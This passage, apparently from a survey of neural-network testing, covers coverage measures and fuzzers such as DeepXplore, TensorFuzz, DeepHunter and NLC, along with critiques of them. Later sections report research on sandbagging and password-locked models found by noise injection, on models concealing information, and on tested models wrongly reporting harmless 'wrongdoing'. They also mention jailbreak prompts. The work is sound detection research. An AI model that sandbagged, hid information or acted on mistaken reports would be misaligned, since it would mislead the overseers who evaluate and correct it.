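The last step keeps the number of combinations manageable. Ten features with five sections each have 5^10, or almost 10 million, complete combinations. But they form only 45 pairs, each with 25 combinations, for a total of 1,125. A single test covers 45 of these, one for each pair. The tester makes sure that, for example, the tests include thick digits with every degree of slant, but doesn't check every combination of all ten features.

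Dola's doctoral thesis, *Distribution-Aware Testing of Neural Networks Using Deep Generative Models*, reports that this measure is more sensitive than earlier coverage measures to the diversity of features in a test suite. It also doesn't give credit for the strange inputs that raise boundary coverage. *TEASMA* (2023) explains that this measure counts only inputs that resemble the training data, whereas neuron-based measures also count inputs that don't.

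That restriction can also hide problems. If the training images for a self-driving car contain no snow, the autoencoder may reject snowy roads as invalid, and the coverage report will not show that they are missing from the tests. The measure also does not depend on what the network under test has learned. A test suite would have the same coverage for two networks trained on the same images, even if one handled thick and thin digits equally well and the other failed on all the thick ones.

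## How has fuzzing been adapted to neural networks, and what has it found?

AFL needs seeds, a way to alter them, feedback on which altered inputs to keep, and an oracle. Its versions of these don't work well on neural networks because random bit flips turn most photographs into noise, the record of branches taken hardly changes between inputs, and networks rarely crash. In 2017 and 2018, researchers built three systems that replaced these parts in different ways.

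| | AFL | DeepXplore (2017) | TensorFuzz (2018) | DeepHunter (2018) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seeds | Files from the tester | Inputs on which several networks agree | Valid images or text | Images that the network classifies correctly |
| Changes | Random edits to bits and bytes | Small steps calculated from the networks themselves | Random noise, or edits to single characters | Blurring, rotation and six other image changes |
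| Feedback | New branch transitions and counts | Neurons that no test has activated yet | Activations far from all earlier ones | New coverage on one of six measures |
| Oracle | The program crashes | One network disagrees with the others | A check that the tester writes | The network's answer changes |

### DeepXplore

DeepXplore tests several networks trained for the same task. For example, it starts with a photograph that they all classify as a car and searches for a version that one of them classifies as something else. At the same time, it tries to activate a neuron that no earlier test has activated.

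The search relies on gradients. For each pixel, the gradient gives the amount by which a tiny increase in brightness would raise or lower a chosen number that the network computes. DeepXplore picks one network j and one inactive neuron n at random, and tries to increase

score(x) = (sum of Fₖ(x) over the other networks k) − λ₁·Fⱼ(x) + λ₂·fₙ(x).

Here Fₖ(x) is the probability that network k assigns to the seed's original class, and fₙ(x) is the activation of neuron n. The tester sets λ₁ and λ₂ to weight the goals. The score is higher when the other networks are confident that the image shows a car, when network j is less confident, or when the neuron is more active. DeepXplore repeatedly changes the image slightly in the direction of the score's gradient, recalculating each time, until network j disagrees with the others.

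AFL gets no guidance when a program checks for a whole word in a single step, because all wrong guesses produce the same coverage. A neural network's outputs usually shift a little with every small change to the input, which gives the search a direction. This may be why DeepXplore works without a growing queue like AFL's. It starts each search from one of the original seeds.

Following the gradient freely could produce unrealistic images, so Pei and colleagues restricted the changes. For photographs, DeepXplore could make the whole image lighter or darker, cover one rectangle, or add small black patches that resemble dirt on a lens. For networks that detect malicious Android apps, it could only add entries to the file that declares an app's features and permissions, so that the app would still work.

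Pei and colleagues tested 15 networks, three for each of five tasks. For each network, they started from 2,000 seed inputs and found between 789 and 2,000 inputs on which networks for the same task disagreed. In one case, a driving network correctly steered left on a photograph of a road but steered right, into the guard rail, on a slightly darker version.

DeepXplore compared its test inputs with random test images and with adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has altered slightly to make a model get them wrong. DeepXplore's inputs covered about a third more neurons than either. But the method was designed to raise neuron coverage, so this result is weak evidence that it is better at finding failures.

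A more informative experiment compared results with and without the coverage goal. In three runs on handwritten digits, adding the goal reduced disagreements from 871 to 776, from 789 to 680 and from 734 to 658. The altered images were further from their seeds on average with the goal, which Pei and colleagues take as a sign of greater diversity. However, two images can both be far from their seeds and still cause failures for the same reason.

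### TensorFuzz

TensorFuzz follows AFL's loop more closely. It keeps a queue of inputs, alters one of them at random, and adds the result to the queue if the network's activations are far enough from any it has already stored:

keep x if ‖a(x) − a(s)‖ > L for every stored input s.

Here a(x) is the list of activations for x, the double bars mean ordinary geometric distance, and the tester chooses L. In practice, the software uses a fast approximate method to look up only the nearest stored list.

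For example, suppose a tester fuzzes the three-neuron network from the previous section, with (1, 0.5) and (0.5, 1) in the queue and L set to 0.3. The input (0.9, 0.4) has activations only 0.2 away from those of (1, 0.5), so TensorFuzz would discard it. The input (0.6, 0.2), which the network gets wrong, has activations 0.51 away from those of its nearest neighbour, so TensorFuzz would keep it.

Without the threshold L, almost every input would count as new. L serves a similar purpose to the ranges into which AFL sorts its branch counts. The tester must also choose which activations to compare, and Odena and Goodfellow often got good results using only the last layer or the one before it. Nobody knows how many sufficiently different sets of activations a network can produce, so testers can use this measure to guide a search but not to calculate what percentage of the network they have covered.

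Odena and Goodfellow reported three experiments:

- They trained a digit-reading network with a deliberately unsafe calculation that could return "not a number", the result a computer gives for operations such as 0 divided by 0. None of the images in the MNIST collection triggered the error. TensorFuzz triggered it in all ten runs, while random search failed in all ten, with 100,000 samples in each.
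- They converted another digit-reading network from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers. Developers often reduce precision in this way, which they call quantisation, to make a network smaller and faster. The two versions agreed on all 10,000 test images. TensorFuzz found an altered image on which they disagreed for about 70 per cent of the seeds it tried, and random search found no new disagreements with the same number of changes.
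- They fuzzed a small language model trained on Shakespeare for 24 hours. TensorFuzz got it to produce six of ten forbidden words, compared with one for random search. Both methods made the model repeat words too many times in a row.

The numerical error is the closest of these to an ordinary software bug. It has a definite cause in the code, and the oracle raises almost no false positives. But the researchers planted it, so the experiment doesn't show how common such errors are in real networks. The language-model result is weaker evidence because it comes from one run of each method.

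### DeepHunter

TensorFuzz altered images only by adding noise. In *DeepHunter*, Xie, Ma and colleagues (2018) used a wider range of changes and tried to ensure that a person would still see the same thing in the altered image. DeepHunter can change an image's contrast or brightness, blur it, add noise, or shift, scale, shear or rotate it. It makes at most one geometric change to any image, because several in a row are more likely to make the image meaningless.

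DeepHunter lets changes to pixel values accumulate within limits. If it has changed less than a fraction α of the pixels, those pixels can take any value. Otherwise, every change must be smaller than β × 255, where 255 is the full range of brightness. For example, with α at 0.02 and β at 0.2, up to 15 of the 784 pixels in a digit image can take any value, but if more than 15 change, each must change by less than 51.

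DeepHunter alters images in batches because networks can process many at once. It keeps a batch if the batch increases coverage on the chosen measure. It lists images that change the network's answer separately, as failures.

Xie and colleagues ran the fuzzer on seven networks for 24 hours with each of six coverage measures. Depending on the network and the measure, it produced anywhere from zero to 16,600 images that the network got wrong. When neuron coverage guided the search on ResNet-20, a photo classifier, coverage stopped rising after 24 batches, at only about 11 per cent. From then on the fuzzer kept no altered images, so every new image was one change away from an image it already had, and a single change rarely caused an error.

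DeepHunter's images also exposed differences after quantisation. On ResNet-50, a larger classifier, between 11,793 and 58,747 images revealed an error when the researchers converted all the weights to 16 bits. For each of the other six networks, fewer than 1,200 images did. A developer might therefore check ResNet-50 carefully before releasing the 16-bit version, although we can't tell how often the conversion caused an error without the total number of images tested.

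The 2018 experiments compared coverage measures with one another but not with unguided search. A later paper, *Coverage-guided Fuzzing for Feedforward Neural Networks* by Xie, Chen and colleagues, made that comparison on a small digit-reading network. Unguided search found 390 errors, and guided search found between 1,124 and 2,096, depending on the coverage measure.

The choice of seeds mattered about as much. When guided by neuron coverage, DeepHunter found 2,096 errors by favouring less-used seeds, 2,030 by choosing seeds at random, and only 680 by using TensorFuzz's rule of favouring recent seeds. So coverage was only one of several differences that affected the results. These figures come from a single network with 148 neurons.

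### New failures or more adversarial examples?

The large totals are hard to compare with the bug counts in earlier sections. Böhme and colleagues could reduce their fuzzers' reports to distinct bugs, but there is no established way to do this for a network, because a wrong answer usually isn't caused by a single faulty line of code. Pei and colleagues acknowledge that a tester can create many failing images with the same cause by slightly changing one of them. The 16,600 images could therefore represent hundreds of weaknesses or only a few.

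Some of these failures have an identifiable cause. The numerical error came from an unsafe formula, and the quantisation errors from lost precision. Pei and colleagues also trained a network on digits after mislabelling 30 per cent of the 9s as 1s. They used DeepXplore to generate images that this network classified as 1 but a network trained on the correct labels classified as 9, then looked for the most similar training images. This identified 95.6 per cent of the mislabelled images. A developer who discovered such a problem would know what to fix, but the method needed a correctly trained network for comparison, which the developer may not have.

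Most of the other finds are closer to adversarial examples. DeepXplore searches for them much as an attacker would, using gradients to push an image across the boundary between two classes. Riccio and Tonella (2022), in *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, argue that tools that alter pixels directly mainly produce adversarial inputs. They consider these tools more relevant to security than to ordinary use, because cameras rarely corrupt pixels in this way unless they malfunction.

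This seems right for carefully chosen noise but too strong for changes in lighting or angle. A self-driving car will encounter dark roads, so a network that steers differently when the image gets slightly darker has a practical problem even if nobody attacks it. The main contribution of these systems was probably to find such failures automatically and in large numbers. They provide much less evidence of previously unknown kinds of failure.

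### Invalid inputs and changed labels

All this assumes that the altered image still shows what the seed showed. If a tool turns a 5 into a 6 and the network classifies it as a 6, the tool will report an error even though the network is right.

Riccio and Tonella checked this assumption for five tools, including DeepXplore, which they modified to test one network at a time. Each tool used handwritten 5s to generate 100 images that a network misclassified, and photographs of the house number 5 to generate another 100. Four tools also generated 20 images each from photographs of pizza. The researchers then asked 220 people what the images showed, with two people judging each image. An image was valid if people could confidently assign it to one of the possible classes. The researchers discarded images on which the two people disagreed.

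The table shows the results for house numbers, the worst of the three. The last column is the product of the other two and gives the share of judged images that were real failures.

| Tool | Valid | Valid images that still showed a 5 | Real failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepXplore | 77% | 79% | 61% |
| DLFuzz | 96% | 50% | 48% |
| Feature Perturbations | 81% | 46% | 37% |
| Sinvad | 90% | 9% | 8% |
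| DeepJanus | 61% | 9% | 5% |

On average, only 38 per cent of the valid house numbers kept their original label. The share was higher for the other images. Among DeepXplore's valid images, 92 per cent of the handwritten digits and 94 per cent of the pizza images kept their label.

Sinvad shows why a realistic image isn't necessarily a good test. It uses a generative model trained to produce images like those in the training data, and changes the compressed numbers from which the model builds an image. The results often looked like real house numbers, but people usually read them as a digit other than the intended 5, so most of the supposed failures were false positives.

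Software that checks validity automatically can reject many usable tests because they differ from the training data. Riccio and Tonella tried two checkers, both based on variational autoencoders, the networks that compress and rebuild images in the previous section. The checkers accepted 84 per cent of the images overall, and their results matched people's judgements in 78 per cent of cases. But they rejected 65 per cent of DeepXplore's handwritten digits, although people considered 81 per cent of them valid. They also rejected nearly all of DeepJanus's house numbers, which were black and white, unlike the training images, although people could still recognise 61 per cent of them.

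The exact percentages may not apply elsewhere, because the study used one class from each collection and didn't include TensorFuzz or DeepHunter. DeepHunter's limits on changes might preserve labels better, but they rest on the same assumption. A count of failures from any such tool means little until people have checked a sample of those failures.

### Language models as testers

Researchers still develop fuzzers for this kind of network, as in *Tensor-Based Batch Fuzzing with Adaptive Perturbation Scaling for Deep Neural Networks* (2026). But changing an LLM's input one character at a time mostly produces spelling mistakes. Testers now often have one LLM write test scenarios and another judge the results. Some researchers have also built prompt fuzzers, such as *PAPILLON* by Gong, Li and colleagues, that search for ways around a model's safety training.

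Petri, an open-source tool that Anthropic released in 2025, starts from seeds, which are short written instructions that describe a situation to explore. An "auditor" model turns each seed into a conversation with the model under test, simulating the user and the results of any software tools that the tested model tries to use. The auditor can also return to an earlier point in the conversation and try something else. A "judge" model then scores the transcript for behaviours such as deception.

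Anthropic's first trial used 111 instructions on 14 models. One finding was that models placed in a fictional company sometimes tried to report wrongdoing even when the supposed wrongdoing was plainly harmless, such as putting sugar in sweets. This behaviour shows a mistake in the model's judgement that a tester can describe in words. It differs from an adversarial example, which is a slightly altered version of an input that the model handles correctly.

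Bloom, which Anthropic released later in 2025, measures one behaviour at a time. A researcher describes the behaviour, and LLMs define what counts as an example, write scenarios that might elicit it, run them and score the results. Bloom then reports how often the behaviour appeared. Its oracle is also a model, and the oracle's mistakes can affect every figure. On 40 transcripts, the scores from Anthropic's best judge had a correlation of 0.86 with people's scores, which is high, but the judge can still be wrong in individual cases.

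Neither tool examines the tested model's neurons. Their equivalent of coverage is the range of scenarios, which depends on the instructions or behaviours that people choose and on what the scenario-writing model can generate. If neither the people's choices nor the model's scenarios include a kind of situation, extra runs will not reveal that it is missing.

*Rainbow Teaming* (Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues, 2024) makes coverage more explicit with an archive, a grid in which each cell represents a combination of named categories. In a test of question answering, the categories were topic, question length and question word. An LLM rewrote an existing question to fit a particular cell, such as a long question about history that begins with "who". The new question replaced the one in that cell if it was better at exposing errors. This keeps the search from filling the archive with variations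 on one successful question.

The share of cells in which testing has found a question the model gets wrong is easier to interpret than neuron coverage. If no long question about history has exposed an error, a tester can see what to try next. The model could be good at history, or the search could have been poor.

But AFL's branches come from the program itself, including branches the tester didn't know existed, whereas the researchers chose the archive's categories. Those categories can be interpreted, unlike the measure they replaced, but they would be the same for any model. The grid can be full even if nobody has tested for failures that depend on something the researchers didn't think to include, such as a false statement earlier in the conversation.

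### Adding noise to the model

Some researchers also use "fuzzing" to mean adding random noise to a model's weights or activations while leaving the input unchanged. This resembles making mutants, the deliberately altered programs described in the section on code coverage, but its purpose is to expose behaviour that the model may be hiding.

One such behaviour is sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does worse on a test than it could. Tice and colleagues (2024), in *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models*, added noise to models they had instructed to sandbag and to "password-locked" models, which are trained to perform badly unless the prompt contains a password. Noise normally worsens a model's performance, so an improved score suggests the model had been performing below its ability.

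The researchers gradually increased the strength of the noise and tried five random sets of it. This consistently raised the scores of the sandbagging models. Even a single set usually raised a model's score by more than noise ever did when the same model wasn't sandbagging. This happened in 61 to 100 per cent of single-set trials, depending on the model. When the researchers gave the password-locked models their password, noise never improved the scores.

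The researchers had made these models sandbag, and a model that learned to sandbag during ordinary training might respond differently. Tice and colleagues also found no consistent scaling factor across models and tests, so a tester can't assume that what works on one model will work the same way on another.

Roger (2025), in *fuzzing llms sometimes makes them reveal their secrets*, explores whether noise can also make a model disclose information it is concealing. The noise often makes the model say false things too, so the method is most useful when someone can check the answers or when occasional errors do little harm. In one experiment, he used noise while generating answers for further training, then tested the model without noise on 100 problems. He found the noise "surprisingly ineffective", though he suspects that better algorithms would help.

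A reader commenting on Roger's post suggested that noise works because deception is more complex than honesty and so breaks down first. If so, the method may work less well as models get more capable. On very difficult tasks, the noise might destroy a model's ability to do the task before it stops the deception, and the tester would then see only a low score.

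## Does higher neuron coverage expose more failures?

The best evidence that higher neuron coverage exposes more failures comes from adversarial examples and early fuzzers. Ma and colleagues found that most of their coverage measures rose when they added adversarial examples to ordinary test images. Yuan and colleagues saw a similar effect with boundary coverage, which counts neurons pushed outside their training range. They tested ResNet50, a large image classifier, on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. The 10,000 ordinary test images reached practically none of the boundary regions, while adversarial versions of them reached about 9 per cent. Coverage also seemed to help fuzzers find errors. On the small network where Xie and colleagues compared the two, coverage-guided fuzzing found roughly three to five times as many errors as unguided fuzzing.

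Researchers have used results like these to support three claims: that test suites with higher coverage are more varied, that they expose more failures, and that a search for new coverage will lead to failures. Any of these could be true without the others. For example, a thousand photographs of different animals are varied, but a good classifier may get them all right. A fuzzer guided by coverage could find thousands of failures that are nearly identical.

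### What adversarial examples show

In 2019, Li and others argued that adversarial examples lie throughout the space that these coverage measures divide up. Suppose a measure divides each neuron's activations into bins. If the bins that ordinary images have already reached also contain adversarial examples, a correct answer on one input is weak evidence that the network will handle the next input in that bin correctly. An attacker could also find failures in those bins, so reaching a new bin doesn't cause the failure. Adversarial examples may raise coverage because they produce unusual activations, and cause errors because someone designed them to.

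*Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks through Test Case Diversity* (Aghababaeyan, Abdellatif and colleagues, 2021) describes software testers' assumption that inputs that run the same code are roughly interchangeable, so either all of them fail or none do. This is only approximately true of ordinary programs, and adversarial examples routinely violate it in neural networks, since a tiny change to a correctly classified image can produce an error.

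An experiment by Yuan and colleagues supports the objection. They used two standard attacks to alter 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images without changing the network's answers. With one attack, the altered images reached 3.3 per cent of ResNet50's boundary regions, while 10,000 unaltered images had reached almost none. The alterations themselves had therefore raised boundary coverage without causing any errors. The other attack didn't raise boundary coverage at all.

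The link between coverage and failures also seems to disappear when testers use only natural images. Aghababaeyan and colleagues cite several studies that found a positive correlation when the test suites included adversarial examples but no significant correlation when they didn't.

### Raising coverage on purpose

Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, tested what happens when a tester deliberately raises neuron coverage. They took two standard attacks and added a term that rewards activating more neurons. For one of the attacks, the search looks for a change d to an image x that minimises

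a·loss(x + d) + size(d) + λ·(sum of unevenness(layer) over the chosen layers).

The loss falls as the network gets closer to making a mistake, and the constant a sets the loss's weight. The size of d is the largest change to any pixel. Unevenness measures how far a layer's activations are from being equal, so a larger λ pushes the activations of inactive neurons towards the average and raises coverage.

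The researchers generated 2,095 test suites of 100 images each for eight networks, which had between 478 and 563,210 neurons and handled digits, photographs or road scenes. At a threshold of 0.2, the extra term raised neuron coverage by 17 per cent of its original value on average. They then calculated how coverage correlated with three properties of the suites:

- failures, meaning the share of images that the network got wrong;
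- naturalness, which they estimated with two automatic scores that researchers use to judge computer-generated images;
- balance, meaning how evenly the network's answers were spread across the classes.

For each property, they obtained 64 correlations from different combinations of network, attack and threshold. They counted a correlation as strong if it was at least 0.7.

| Property | Strong positive correlations | Negative correlations |
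|---|---|---|
| Failures | 2 | 33 |
| Naturalness | 1 | 44 |
| Balance | 3 | 21 |

The two strong positive correlations between coverage and failures came from one digit-reading network under one attack, at thresholds of 0.2 and 0.5. At a threshold of 0, the same network and attack gave a correlation of −0.67, so a tester who used only one threshold could have reached the opposite conclusion.

The wrong answers were spread less evenly across classes because some classes activate more neurons than others. An attack designed to increase coverage tends to push images towards the classes that activate more neurons, so the network gives the same few wrong answers repeatedly.

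Part of the drop in failures probably has little to do with coverage. On average, the attacks succeeded on 65 per cent of images when λ was 0, 53 per cent when it was 1 and 35 per cent when it was 100,000. An attack that must also even out the activations has less freedom to cause a mistake, and many other secondary goals might have had the same effect. DeepXplore likewise found fewer disagreements when it also tried to increase coverage. These results are good evidence against making neuron coverage a goal of this kind of search, but weaker evidence about whether the coverage of an existing test suite predicts failures. Harel-Canada and colleagues similarly warn against using neuron coverage as the objective when generating tests, but don't call it useless.

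### Retraining on the failures

Even if guided fuzzing finds fewer failures, the ones it finds could be more useful. Developers often try to repair a network by adding the images it got wrong, with the correct labels, to its training data and retraining it. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2022) tested whether images that raise coverage are better for this. The study repeated and extended earlier work by Yan and colleagues, using four image collections and nine networks.

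In one study, researchers altered training images with DeepHunter, kept those that the network misclassified, and split them by whether they raised coverage. They then retrained networks on each group and compared the results on 11 measures, such as how often the retrained network misclassified adversarial examples. None of the differences was statistically significant, with p-values from 0.079 to 0.487. A p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the two groups were equally useful. These results give developers no reason to prefer images that raise coverage, though they don't prove that the groups were equally useful, because a small difference can be hard to detect.

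Yang and colleagues also compared DeepHunter with two attacks that use gradients to calculate which pixel changes will cause an error. The attacks caused significantly more misclassifications, which is unsurprising because DeepHunter tries changes at random and checks only whether coverage rises.

DeepHunter and the gradient attacks find different failures, however, so comparing them only by the number of failures would miss what DeepHunter adds. Networks retrained to resist the gradient attacks became slightly worse on DeepHunter's images. DeepHunter's failures remained hard to repair even when the researchers limited it to changes in pixel values, such as brightness and noise, so its ability to rotate and blur images, which the attacks lack, doesn't seem to fully explain the difference.

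### Counting causes instead of images

Many misclassified images may have the same cause, so a suite with more of them isn't necessarily better. Aghababaeyan and colleagues tried to estimate the number of separate causes, which they call faults, by grouping similar mistakes:

1. They collected the training and test images that a network misclassified.
2. They used another network, VGG-16, to describe each image with 512 numbers, and added the correct class and the network's wrong answer.
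3. They compressed these descriptions and used a clustering program to find dense groups.
4. They treated each group as one fault and discarded images that didn't fit any group.

For example, they grouped the mistakes of one digit-reading network, including 1,215 on test images, into 85 faults. To check whether such groups were meaningful, they took the ten largest groups for each of two photo classifiers and retrained the classifier on 85 per cent of one group at a time. On average, the retrained classifiers got 67 and 69 per cent of that group's remaining images right, compared with 28 and 30 per cent of the images in other groups. The groups therefore seem to reflect real differences between mistakes, although the improvement on other groups shows that their causes overlap.

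They then drew random test suites and compared the number of faults in each with its coverage and with its geometric diversity. If V is a table with one row of image features per test, then

diversity(S) = det(V·Vᵀ),

where det is the determinant, which here gives the square of the volume that the rows span. For example, two images with the features (1, 0) and (0, 1) have a diversity of 1. If the second image has the features (0.8, 0.6), which are closer to the first, diversity falls to 0.36. It is 0 if the two images are identical. The calculation doesn't involve the network under test.

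For four of the networks, test suite diversity had a correlation of 0.25 to 0.39 with the number of faults. Neuron coverage correlated significantly with faults in only 2 of 20 comparisons, and about one would be expected by chance. Some other coverage measures did better, but not consistently. On one digit-reading network, boundary coverage had a correlation of −0.30 with faults in suites of 100 images and +0.32 in suites of 200. The researchers compared only suites of the same size, so the number of tests can't explain these results, as it can in some studies of code coverage. They also found no correlation between coverage and diversity, which counts against the claim that coverage measures how varied a suite is.

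Diversity is still a weak predictor, since a correlation of 0.3 leaves most of the variation in faults unexplained. The result also depends on how the researchers counted faults. In preliminary experiments, neither diversity nor coverage correlated significantly with the plain share of misclassified images. The researchers also used VGG-16 features for both the diversity scores and the fault groups, which could inflate the correlation between them. They checked for a related problem, that test suites with more kinds of image would automatically contain more faults, and found no sign of it in the two networks they examined.

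### Measuring a whole layer

Yuan and colleagues accepted much of the criticism but blamed the older measures rather than the idea of coverage. They proposed eight requirements for a better measure. It should use exact activations instead of thresholds, and account for correlations between neurons, how a layer's activations are distributed, and how densely they cluster. It should also be able to use the training data, run efficiently on standard hardware, update with little computation as new tests arrive, and require no settings from the tester.

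Their own measure, NeuraL Coverage (NLC), is based on covariance. The covariance of neurons i and j is the average, over all tests, of

(aᵢ − average of aᵢ) × (aⱼ − average of aⱼ),

where aᵢ is the activation of neuron i. It is positive if the two neurons tend to rise together and negative if one tends to rise when the other falls. The covariance of a neuron with itself is its variance, which measures how widely its activations are spread. For a layer of m neurons,

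NLC(layer) = (sum of |covariance(i, j)| over all i and j) / m²,

and the score for the network is the sum over its layers.

In the three-neuron network for finding the larger of two numbers, the tests (1, 0.5) and (0.5, 1) already reach 100 per cent neuron coverage, so adding the failing input (0.6, 0.2) can't raise it. Adding that input does raise NLC, from about 0.028 to about 0.039, so a search guided by NLC would keep it.

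To test whether NLC reflects diversity, the researchers compared three sets of images: an ordinary test set, a set of the same size made by adding noise to 100 of its images, and a set ten times as large made in the same way. They argued that the ordinary set is the most diverse and the small noisy set the least. Most of the older measures scored the large noisy set highest, which suggests that they respond more to the number of images than to their variety. On ResNet50 and CIFAR-10, for instance, the large noisy set raised neuron coverage by 4.5 percentage points beyond the training data, compared with 2.2 for the ordinary set. NLC ranked the sets as expected, scoring the ordinary set 1.03, the large noisy set 0.47 and the small noisy set 0.05.

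NLC also guided fuzzing well. The table shows results for ResNet50 on CIFAR-10 and on ImageNet, a much larger collection with 1,000 classes. Each cell gives the number of images the network misclassified and the number the fuzzer kept.

| Guidance | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4,730 of 10,000 | 6,448 of 10,000 |
| Neuron coverage | 1,063 of 1,817 | 3,309 of 4,157 |
| Boundary coverage | 8 of 10 | 5 of 6 |
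| Patterns of the most active neurons | 5,983 of 9,380 | 7,190 of 10,000 |
| NLC | 8,716 of 10,000 | 9,975 of 10,000 |

Fuzzing guided by neuron coverage found fewer failures than unguided fuzzing because so few altered images raised coverage. However, a larger share of the images it kept were failures. NLC can register small changes in activations, so the fuzzer always had a signal to guide its search. On ImageNet, the network's wrong answers spanned 732 classes with NLC and 595 without guidance.

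The comparison with unguided fuzzing is uneven in two ways. The guided fuzzers could try up to 50 alterations of a seed before moving on, while the unguided one kept the first, but only the guided fuzzers had to limit how much they changed an image. Those limits were loose, since a fuzzer could change almost a fifth of the pixels by any amount, and the researchers did not have people check that the altered images still showed the same thing. The comparison between coverage measures is fairer because all the guided fuzzers followed the same rules. It supports the claim that some coverage measures can guide a search, but on this evidence plain neuron coverage isn't one of them.

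### When more tests lower the score

*Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* (Kim, Humbatova and colleagues, 2026) argues that NLC isn't really a coverage measure. Running another test can't undo what earlier tests have covered, so coverage should never fall when a suite grows. But NLC is based on variance, which can fall. Suppose two tests give a neuron activations of +10 and −10. The average is 0 and the variance is (100 + 100)/2 = 100. Adding two tests with activations of +5 and −5 lowers the variance to (100 + 100 + 25 + 25)/4 = 62.5.

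Yuan and colleagues had noticed this problem and dealt with it by updating the score only when a new test raises it. The score then depends on the order of the tests. If +10 and −10 come first, the score is 100 and the other two tests are ignored. If +5 and −5 come first, the score starts at 25 and rises to 62.5 when the other two are added. Kim and colleagues measured the effect on real networks by shuffling each test set 20 times. The lowest score was 0.8 to 4.2 per cent below the highest on CIFAR-10, and 7.5 to 10.4 per cent below it on ImageNet.

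These differences are too small to overturn a result like 1.03 against 0.47. They matter more when a developer is checking whether a few extra tests improved a suite, because shuffling the existing tests could change the score as much as adding the new ones.

NLC also has no maximum, so a developer can't tell from a score of 400 how much is left to test, whereas one who has covered 80 per cent of a program's branches knows that 20 per cent remain. Yuan and colleagues advise developers to push the score as high as they can, and suggest that a score that has stopped rising means the tests have explored nearly all of the network's behaviour. But a score could also stop rising because the fuzzer has run out of useful alterations. Older measures have a maximum because they divide activations into a fixed number of regions, but the tester has to choose those regions, which NLC was meant to avoid.

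NLC also loses information when it combines its numbers into one score. In every case that Kim and colleagues examined, a network's last layer contributed over 89 per cent of the total, so the score hardly reflected the other layers. Adding up covariances can also give the same score to two quite different patterns of correlation. Kim and colleagues suggest using the determinant of the covariance matrix instead, similar to how geometric diversity uses one, but concede that this wouldn't solve the main problems.

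Kim and colleagues also dispute the rankings that Yuan and colleagues used to judge the measures. For one ranking, Yuan's team assumed that a good measure should score ordinary test images above images with harmless adversarial changes, because the harmless changes cause no errors. Kim's team tried both sets on 101 mutants, which are networks containing deliberate mistakes of the kind developers make. The ordinary images detected 44 mutants and the altered images detected 46. The difference is tiny, but it undermines the assumption that the altered images must be weaker tests. Kim's team doesn't object to the design of the fuzzing experiment, so their critique doesn't affect NLC's best result.

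Two of these critics, Jinhan Kim and Shin Yoo, had earlier helped invent surprise coverage, a rival measure that did poorly in the NLC experiments. But the variance objection doesn't depend on their neutrality, because anyone can check the example by hand.

### Choosing which images to label

A developer may have a million unlabelled photographs and enough money for people to label a thousand. It makes sense to choose the ones that the network is most likely to get wrong. One simple method, DeepGini, uses only the probabilities that the network assigns to the possible classes:

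uncertainty = 1 − (sum of the squared probabilities).

If the network assigns one image probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 for three classes, the image's score is 0.58. If it assigns another image 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01, that image's score is about 0.04, so the developer would label the first image before the second.

Weiss and Tonella (2022) repeated earlier comparisons on a large scale and confirmed that DeepGini identified misclassified inputs better than neuron coverage and surprise coverage did. Simpler scores, such as the probability of the network's top prediction, worked about as well as DeepGini. These results seriously weaken the practical case for using coverage to predict failures, because the better-performing scores need no access to the network's internal neurons and take almost no extra computation.

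Uncertainty scores can miss failures too. If a network assigns a 99 per cent probability to "cat" for a photograph of a lorry, the photograph goes to the bottom of the list. The scores also rank only the photographs the developer already has, so they can't reveal that the collection has no photographs of lorries at night.

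## Do coverage measures work on large language models?

Most of the evidence so far comes from image classifiers. Coverage is harder to measure and interpret in LLMs, because they usually have many more neurons, compute new activations for every token, and often write text instead of choosing from a list of classes.

### Measuring coverage on text

Boundary, k-multisection and surprise coverage need too much data for large language models because they rely on activations from the whole training set. In *Understanding the Effectiveness of Coverage Criteria for Large Language Models*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2024) needed 5.2 terabytes to store the activations for 8,000 prompts, by their estimate 0.0002 per cent of the training data. They therefore used only measures that work without the training data, including neuron coverage, top-k coverage and NLC.

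A neuron has a separate activation for each token, so the tester also has to decide which activations to count. Zhou and colleagues mainly used those on the last token of the prompt, because the model computes them from the whole prompt. Ren and colleagues averaged each neuron's activations over all the tokens. Averaging can hide a strong response to a single token. For example, if a neuron's activation is 8 on one token of a 40-token prompt and 0 on the rest, its average is 0.2, so it doesn't count as covered at a threshold of 0.25. Using each neuron's highest activation would avoid this, but a few long documents might then cover nearly every neuron.

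Failures are also harder to count, because an LLM's output is open-ended. Researchers therefore tend to study one kind of failure they can recognise, such as a model complying with a request it should refuse.

All these measures require access to the model's activations. Outsiders can compute the measures for a model whose developer has published its weights, but not for one they can reach only through a website or a paid service.

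### Attack prompts and unusual prompts

Zhou and colleagues tested four open models with between 125 million and 27 billion parameters. They started with 1,500 ordinary questions and measured how much neuron coverage rose when they added 500 prompts of another kind. In the attention layers, it rose by an average of 3 per cent for reworded versions of the same questions, 6 per cent for plainly harmful requests, and 15 per cent for jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get past a model's safety training.

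The increase for jailbreaks wasn't just a result of having more prompts. When Zhou and colleagues replaced 500 ordinary questions with jailbreaks, coverage in the attention layers still rose by 5 to 18 per cent, depending on the model. It hardly changed in the ordinary layers of neurons. They concluded that neuron coverage and top-k coverage were relatively effective on LLMs.

However, the jailbreaks in this experiment placed a harmful request inside an unusual template, and the template alone could activate new neurons. Two of the four models had no safety training for a jailbreak to defeat, yet coverage rose by 8 and 24 per cent on them. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that the templates may partly explain the rise in coverage. Testing harmless requests in the same templates would have helped to show how much of the rise came from the templates.

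A measure that counts patterns of the most active neurons failed much as it had on photographs. In the attention layers of Llama-2-7B-Chat, each of 1,500 questions produced a different pattern, even though the researchers recorded only the most active neuron in each layer.

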